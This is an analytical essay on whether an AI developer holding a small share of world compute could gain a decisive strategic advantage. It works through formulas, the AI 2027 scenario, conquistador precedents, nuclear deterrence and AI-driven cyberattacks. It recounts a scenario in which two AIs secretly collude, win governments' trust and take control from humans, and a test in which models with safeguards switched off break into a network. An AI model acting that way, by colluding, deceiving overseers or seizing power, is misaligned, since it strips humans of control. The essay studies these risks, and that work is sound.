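Suppose a leader has 15 percent of the world's compute, its rivals have the other 85 percent, and every copy needs the same number of chips. Let q be the number of weaker copies that can do the work of one stronger copy. By the effective-share formula above, with q in place of m, the leader's share of all the work done is

15q / (15q + 85).

The last column of the table shows what happens if each stronger copy needs three times as many chips.

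| Weaker copies equal to one stronger copy (q) | Leader's share of the work | If stronger copies need three times the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 6% |
| 3 | 35% | 15% |
| 10 | 64% | 37% |
| 30 | 84% | 64% |
| 100 | 95% | 85% |

If running costs are equal, the two sides do the same amount of work when q is about 5.7. But q varies by task. Three weaker copies might easily match one stronger copy at routine programming, while a hundred might all make the same mistake on a hard research problem.

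For some tasks, no number of weaker copies would be enough. Suppose the leader uses a tenth of its copies on such tasks, and that q is 3 for everything else. It would do 32 percent of the ordinary work and all of the hard work, using only 1.5 percent of the world's compute for the latter. If the hard work included finding weaknesses that rivals could neither detect nor repair, having 85 percent of the world's compute would not protect them. Proving difficult theorems, by contrast, would bring the leader prestige but not much power. Weaker models may also be able to block something they could not have invented, for example by installing a patch after the first attack.

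The leader may also need to do more or less work than the rivals resisting it. Let d be the amount of work the leader needs to do for each unit of theirs, and let R be the percentage of the world's compute they use to resist. The leader then needs a q of at least dR/15.

| Share of the world's compute resisting the leader | q needed if attack takes a tenth of the work of defense | If they take equal work | If attack takes three times the work |
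|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.6 | 5.7 | 17 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 2 | 6 |
| 10% | 0.07 | 0.7 | 2 |

A figure below 1 means the leader could win with models no better than its rivals'. The scenario in the 85 percent row is unlikely, because it would require the owners of nearly every chip to drop their other work and cooperate. The leader would also need some of its own chips for other things. If it could spare only a third of them, every figure in the table would triple.

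Compute share still matters throughout the table, since a leader with twice the chips would need only half the q. The exception is tasks that weaker models can't do at all, where compute share stops mattering once the leader has enough chips to do them.

### The case that a small share is enough

A superintelligent workforce might need relatively few chips, according to a forecast written for AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) expects the leading lab to have 15 to 20 percent of the world's compute by the end of 2027. The lab would use 6 percent of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent model, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. (A table in the same forecast gives 600,000 copies.) This comes to about 1 percent of the world's compute, or roughly a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that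 OpenAI already had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

In the same forecast, experiments, training runs and the production of training data take 77 percent of the lab's compute. The lab needs most of its chips to develop the model, and far fewer to run it as a workforce. The estimate is speculative and depends on specialized chips and on algorithms improving so much that a far more capable model is also a fifth of the size.

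A million superintelligent workers might not need to outproduce anyone if one capability were decisive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superhuman hacking might shut down the armed forces of countries without superintelligence, perhaps before the leader had deployed its models widely. This would require that such a capability exist, that defenders have no defense against it, and that it succeed before they can respond. Older systems that don't depend on networks, including some nuclear weapons, make the last two conditions hard to meet.

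A leader could also use its advantage to get more chips. In AI 2027, American officials draw up a plan to take data centers from the trailing companies under the Defense Production Act and give them to the leading lab, which would raise its share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 percent. The lab's large share would then result from its lead. But the government could take the chips back, so the government might have the decisive advantage instead of the lab.

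A lab might instead offer chip owners a share of its profits, or its models might persuade them to help. This could work if the owners expected to do better as allies than as rivals. But they would have reason to worry about what the lab would do once it no longer needed them, and an owner who became suspicious could cut the power to the chips.

### Compute shares in AI 2027

In the scenario, China has about 12 percent of the world's compute in mid-2026 and is six months behind OpenBrain, the fictional leading American lab. China then pools its chips under one developer, DeepCent, and steals one of OpenBrain's models. By August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. At that point China has 10 percent of the world's compute, OpenBrain has 20 percent, and all American companies together have 70 percent.

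These shares are realistic so far. Dean expected the leading lab to have about 9 percent of the world's compute around the end of 2025, a little less than the 11 to 15 percent that OpenAI probably had. EU 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives 11 percent as a plausible Chinese share for 2026.

OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent depends heavily on chips. OpenBrain can lead with only 20 percent of the world's compute because DeepCent, its closest rival, uses just 7.5 percent, or about three quarters of China's compute. OpenBrain therefore has 2.7 times as much. AI speeds up research 25-fold at OpenBrain and tenfold at DeepCent. That ratio of 2.5 is close to what the race models above predict for two automated labs when experiments are the bottleneck.

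AI 2027 describes a scenario in which, by September 2027, a developer called OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a model that is better at AI research than any human, each at about 50 times human speed. A shortage of compute for experiments limits the speedup in algorithmic progress to about 50-fold, but at that pace a two-month lead equals more than eight years of ordinary progress. The lead can be this large despite a severe compute bottleneck because AI 2027 assumes the bottleneck takes effect only after research has become very fast.

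The other American companies together have 50 percent of the world's compute, more than twice as much as OpenBrain. OpenBrain's lead depends on these companies staying separate and not learning its methods. If they pooled their chips and obtained its model, they could run more copies and more experiments than OpenBrain could.

OpenBrain's AI never defeats the Chinese one, even in the ending where the race continues. Both countries spend 2028 building robots and weapons, and by year's end they are making a million robots a month. In 2029 the two AIs, now pursuing their own goals, secretly agree to share power instead of fighting. The stronger AI, with 20 percent of the world's compute against the other's 10 percent, gets a better position but still has to bargain. Together they take control from humans only after winning the trust of both governments, which gives them access to far more chips,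 factories and weapons than OpenBrain started with.

### How long a lead has to be

Aschenbrenner expects a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to be militarily decisive, and compares it to the 20-to-30-year technological lead that American-led forces had over Iraq in 1991. He adds that a lead of months might be enough if AI progress were very fast, because those months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI.

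How many months of lead a developer needs for a decisive advantage depends on how much AI speeds up military technology. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade, ten times the normal pace. The table shows what various speeds would mean for a lead.

| Pace of military technology | Normal progress in a six-month lead | Lead worth 25 years of normal progress |
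|---|---|---|
| 10 times normal | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| 30 times | 15 years | 10 months |
| 100 times | 50 years | 3 months |

At the pace that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, Aschenbrenner's one to three years would be about right and a few months would not be enough. They also expect the largest speedups in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive. A lead of a few months is therefore more likely to be decisive in software than in aircraft or missiles, which have to be built and tested.

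Aschenbrenner also estimates that America's lead in algorithms could become equivalent to a cluster 10 or even 100 times as large. If such an advantage applied equally to running models, a lab with 15 percent of the world's compute would do 64 to 95 percent of the work, as in the first table. But he thinks China could easily steal the algorithms from labs with today's security. After such a theft, the balance between the two sides would again depend on their chips, so his case for a decisive lead depends on keeping the algorithms secret as well as developing them quickly.

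Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, considers a slower and more widely shared transition. He argues that a great power with a 30-year technological lead during the industrial era could have conquered the world. If AI makes history move 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough. He put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more.

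His model also shows how a project could lead without doing most of the world's research. Suppose all projects together publish 100 ideas a year, and each year the leader keeps another 10 of its own secret and the runner-up keeps 8. After three years, the leader can use 330 ideas and the runner-up 324, even though the leader discovered only a small part of the ideas it uses.

Kokotajlo later acknowledged a flaw in this argument. Faster progress shrinks the lead a project needs for domination, but it can also shrink the lead the project has. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the leader is a year ahead. If research everywhere becomes ten times as fast and most new ideas are public, the rival gains 100 ideas in the time it once took to gain ten, which cuts the lead to about five weeks. A project benefits from the speedup only if it makes much of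 the progress itself and keeps the results secret. That again favors a lab with a large share of research compute, or one with much better automated researchers than anyone else.

Kokotajlo also considers whether the followers could share their discoveries with each other and shut the leader out. He argues that this would be difficult because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. That was reasonable in 2019, but it is much weaker if AI does the research, since labs could share models and results almost instantly. He also replies that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage. This is sound, but it doesn't show that a lab with 15 percent of the chips could gain one.

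### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A leader might also dominate peacefully, by growing until everyone else's economy was tiny in comparison. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) raises a milder version of this by comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrializing countries pulled ahead of the rest.

Forethought's argument starts from the possibility that AI will make economic growth accelerate, because output can pay for more AI and robots, which produce more output. In its simplest model, an economy that starts at size Y₀ reaches

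Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

after t years, where k sets the speed. Larger economies grow faster. Suppose one bloc starts with 60 percent of world output and grows 5 percent in the first year, while the other starts with 40 percent and grows 3.3 percent. The larger bloc has 67 percent after 10 years, 86 percent after 18, and 98 percent shortly before year 20, when the formula breaks down.

A country with less than half of world output could not do this alone, because the others could trade with one another and grow faster as a group. The United States has about 25 percent. Forethought thinks an early lead in AI could raise that share to about 70 percent, if it had as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution had on Britain's share.

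Even a country with more than half of world output would have to stop its technology from spreading to outgrow the rest of the world, and Forethought considers this the most serious obstacle. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, and German factories, for example, would use them to build robots in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* disagrees, arguing that spying and copying happen at human speed, so even a small nation with a big enough head start could outgrow everyone unless they attacked or blockaded it. The commenter assumes that such a nation could build up its industry before others reacted, which is doubtful because robot production grows slowly.

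In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models two competing economies that differ in technology, use of AI, and hardware. In some simulations, the follower copies and invests fast enough to catch up. In others, a modest lead grows into extreme dominance, even without an intelligence explosion, because using AI widely improves the technology and pays for more hardware. The follower is much more likely to prevent this if it acts while the gap is small. This route to dominance requires enough compute to serve a whole economy, so having only a small share of the world's chips would be a serious handicap for the leader.

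Forethought considers it less likely that a single company could outgrow the world, but still "strikingly plausible". Anthropic, for example, had revenue equivalent to about $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, less than a tenth of a percent of world output. To reach half, it would have to double more than ten times relative to the rest of the world. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. At that rate the company would need more than a decade, even if the rest of the world stopped growing. Anthropic's revenue recently grew twelvefold in a year, but it was selling software, and an economy producing half the world's output would also need mines, factories and power plants.

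## Historical and security cases of winning with fewer resources

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses three European conquests of the early 1500s to argue that a group doesn't need more power than everyone else combined to take over.

### Three conquests with small forces

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlán. On the way to the capital, Cortés gained allies who resented Aztec rule. He entered the city as a visitor, took the emperor hostage and tried to rule through him. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, he fought it, and its survivors joined his army. In mid-1520 the Aztecs drove him out with heavy losses. He returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards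 and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, and defeated an Aztec army of 80,000 to 300,000. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with the allies and took control of them too.

Francisco Pizarro had only 168 soldiers when he reached the Inca empire in 1532. He arranged to meet the emperor, promising that he came in peace, then ambushed the emperor's retinue and captured him. The Inca forces nearby backed away, perhaps because they feared for their ruler's life. Pizarro gave orders through his captive for months, then killed him and took the capital with help from some Inca generals. Manco Inca, Pizarro's puppet ruler, later rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital. Spain did not fully control the region until 1572.

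In 1506, the third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque, helped the king of Portugal plan to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did. He took Goa, in India, in 1510 and Malacca, in what is now Malaysia, in 1511.

| | Mexico | Peru | Indian Ocean ports |
|---|---|---|---|
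| European soldiers | 500, later about 1,000 | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Technology | Steel armor, horses and guns, all new to the Aztecs | The same, all new to the Incas | Somewhat better ships, armor and cannons |
| Disease | Smallpox during the war | An epidemic, along with a civil war | No part |
| Experience | Earlier Spanish conquests, such as the Canary Islands | The example of Cortés | A century of taking ports and building forts around Africa |
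| Local allies | Most of the army | Some Inca generals and a puppet ruler | Rulers with local quarrels |

### Why so few soldiers were enough

Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains these victories. If Cortés had given his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they probably would not have conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo, who is not a historian, guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had done this kind of thing before and their opponents had not. An AI would also lack that experience, but he suggests that higher intelligence might make up for it.

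Another explanation for the Spanish victory in Mexico is that Cortés got control of a coalition that had a large share of the total resources. Spaniards made up only about 1 percent of the attacking army in the final assault, and the whole army was roughly as large as the one it defeated. An AI developer might likewise win over the owners of other chips instead of defeating them. Kokotajlo imagines a similar case in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up in charge.

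Historians give the allies more credit than Kokotajlo does. Matthew Restall shows in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that Spanish commanders throughout the Americas routinely looked for native allies, who had their own reasons to fight. The Tlaxcalans, for example, wanted to bring down an old enemy. J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans of this period had no general military advantage over the great Asian powers, which cared much more about land than the sea. If so, the Portuguese won something that the region's strongest states were not trying very hard to keep. Kokotajlo describes the Portuguese plan as complete by 1513, but that year Albuquerque failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, and Portugal never closed the Red Sea trade route.

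Readers of the essay objected that disease was responsible for much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might be possible only in times of chaos, then withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says that the reading left his overall opinion unchanged. He has a reasonable case, since smallpox also killed Cortés's allies and no epidemic helped Albuquerque. But Albuquerque took ports, while the two small forces that conquered whole empires both did so during epidemics. Smallpox killed the Aztec emperor who had succeeded Cortés's hostage, just as the Spaniards were preparing to return. The concession therefore seems worth keeping, although rapid progress in AI might itself cause plenty of chaos.

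### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo responds to the charge of picking convenient examples by arguing that three such conquerors from one small region in one generation can't be a coincidence. He predicted from the first two cases that there would be a third, and had not heard of Albuquerque until he went looking for it. He also argues that the conquistadors did not have many failures, because the two largest empires in the Americas, the Aztec and the Inca, both fell.

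That argument is based on the number of empires, but the chance of success should be calculated from the number of expeditions, many of which failed. Pizarro had turned back from two earlier voyages toward Peru. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Hernando de Soto took more than 600 men through what is now the southeastern United States from 1539, lost about half of them and conquered nothing that lasted. Such expeditions are much less famous than those of Cortés and Pizarro, so a list of well-known cases will make small forces look more successful than they were.

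Even if 27 of 30 such expeditions had failed, the other three would show that a group can sometimes gain control without starting with a dominant share of resources, though not that it is likely to. A one-in-ten chance might be too low to make an attempt attractive to an AI developer, but the developer's rivals could hardly ignore it.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was in the opposite position after the Second World War. It was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and it produced roughly half of the world's manufactured goods. Yet it did not try to dominate the world by force. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. When Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the Americans and their allies supplied the city by air. The nuclear monopoly also did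 not prevent communist governments from taking power across Eastern Europe.

Sam Winter-Levy, a security researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, discussed why American leaders did not launch a surprise nuclear attack in a March 2026 podcast from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. They thought the public would not tolerate one, and they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor.

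During its nuclear monopoly, the United States had only about nine bombs in 1946 and 50 in 1948. The Harmon Report, a secret 1949 military study of a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities, concluded that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing in Europe. So the monopoly is weak evidence that a country would leave a decisive advantage unused, and better evidence that a country can be the only one with a revolutionary weapon and still have too few to impose its will. An AI developer with the best model but few chips to run it could be in a similar position.

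Later wars also show how hard it is to turn better technology and more resources into control. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but it lost both wars after many years of fighting. The winners had fewer resources, though North Vietnam had a lot of Soviet and Chinese help. But they were fighting to control their own countries, which is much easier than controlling someone else's.

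### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

A country with nuclear weapons can resist a much richer one. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and that the United States and South Korea together produce about a thousand times as much as North Korea. Yet the United States has not been able to force either Russia or North Korea to give up anything it cares about deeply. If this remains true, even a leader with most of the world's compute could not fully dominate a nuclear-armed rival.

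To escape this limit, the leader would have to make sure its rival could not strike back. It could try to destroy all of the rival's weapons at once, block the orders to launch them, or intercept them in flight. Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, expect AI to help with all three, but probably not enough to prevent retaliation. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to find practically every submarine, and it could not test its plan in advance. The defender also has cheap countermeasures, such as decoys, that don't require AI as good as the attacker's.

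Winter-Levy and Lalwani make an exception for very fast progress. If AI improved a country's military faster than its rivals could adapt, the rivals would be vulnerable for a time. A leader that used AI to make better sense of intelligence it already collected might gain such an advantage without anyone noticing, while new weapons and sensors would be easier to see. Even so, Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect political caution and slow institutions to delay any use of a sudden breakthrough.

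Pimpale (2026) is more worried. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, he argues that deterrence has lasted because a disarming attack costs too much, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper for the leading country. For example, defending against $1 million missiles is too expensive if each interceptor costs $10 million, but if an interceptor cost $100,000, the missiles would be too expensive instead.

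In this example, though, the interceptor becomes a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold saving would only bring it down to the price of the missile, and even that looks hard to reach. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 49 to 69 percent of their money on research and administration. If AI did all of that for free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. To reach tenfold, AI would also have to remove about 70 to 80 percent of the cost of building and launching the rockets. Pimpale expects large savings there too, because much of the price of specialized parts covers engineering and testing. This is plausible for parts that companies make in small numbers, but less plausible for a whole industry.

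Pimpale's plan also requires large fleets of satellites and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. Only a government could build these, and rivals would see them going up. Pimpale says that a lagging country could respond by building more weapons or sabotaging the leader's AI program, if it acted early. A developer with a small share of the world's compute could not carry out this plan alone. The analysts therefore disagree mainly about whether a country with both a large lead in AI and a great deal of industry could escape deterrence.

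### Attacks on computer networks

Hacking requires far less industrial capacity, so it is a more likely way for a small share of compute to matter. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that attacks using AI agents had risen markedly since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency found that AI had made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that they were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

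This is reassuring about defenders who follow that advice, but it is weak evidence of what a leading developer could do, because many of the attackers were using cheap open models, which are months behind the best ones. An official at the agency has also warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

A test published a week later used newer models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, another recent OpenAI model, failed every time. Running more copies of GPT-5.6 Sol might not have helped much, so model quality may matter more than the number of copies on this task.

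The attacks also took very little compute. The median cost of a successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Renting one H100 for two and a half days costs about the same. At that price, a developer with 1 percent of the world's chips could attempt as many of these attacks as a developer with 20 percent would ever need.

But the simulated network had no security staff to detect and respond to the intrusion, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The NCSC cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. It thought the newest models could probably get into some British company networks, mainly those with weaker security, and that defenders could probably detect them. It also expected open models to reach a similar level during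 2027, which would give the leader's rivals similar abilities. A developer that wanted to dominate others this way would have to break into many well-defended networks before then, stay in them despite efforts to remove it, and turn that access into lasting control.
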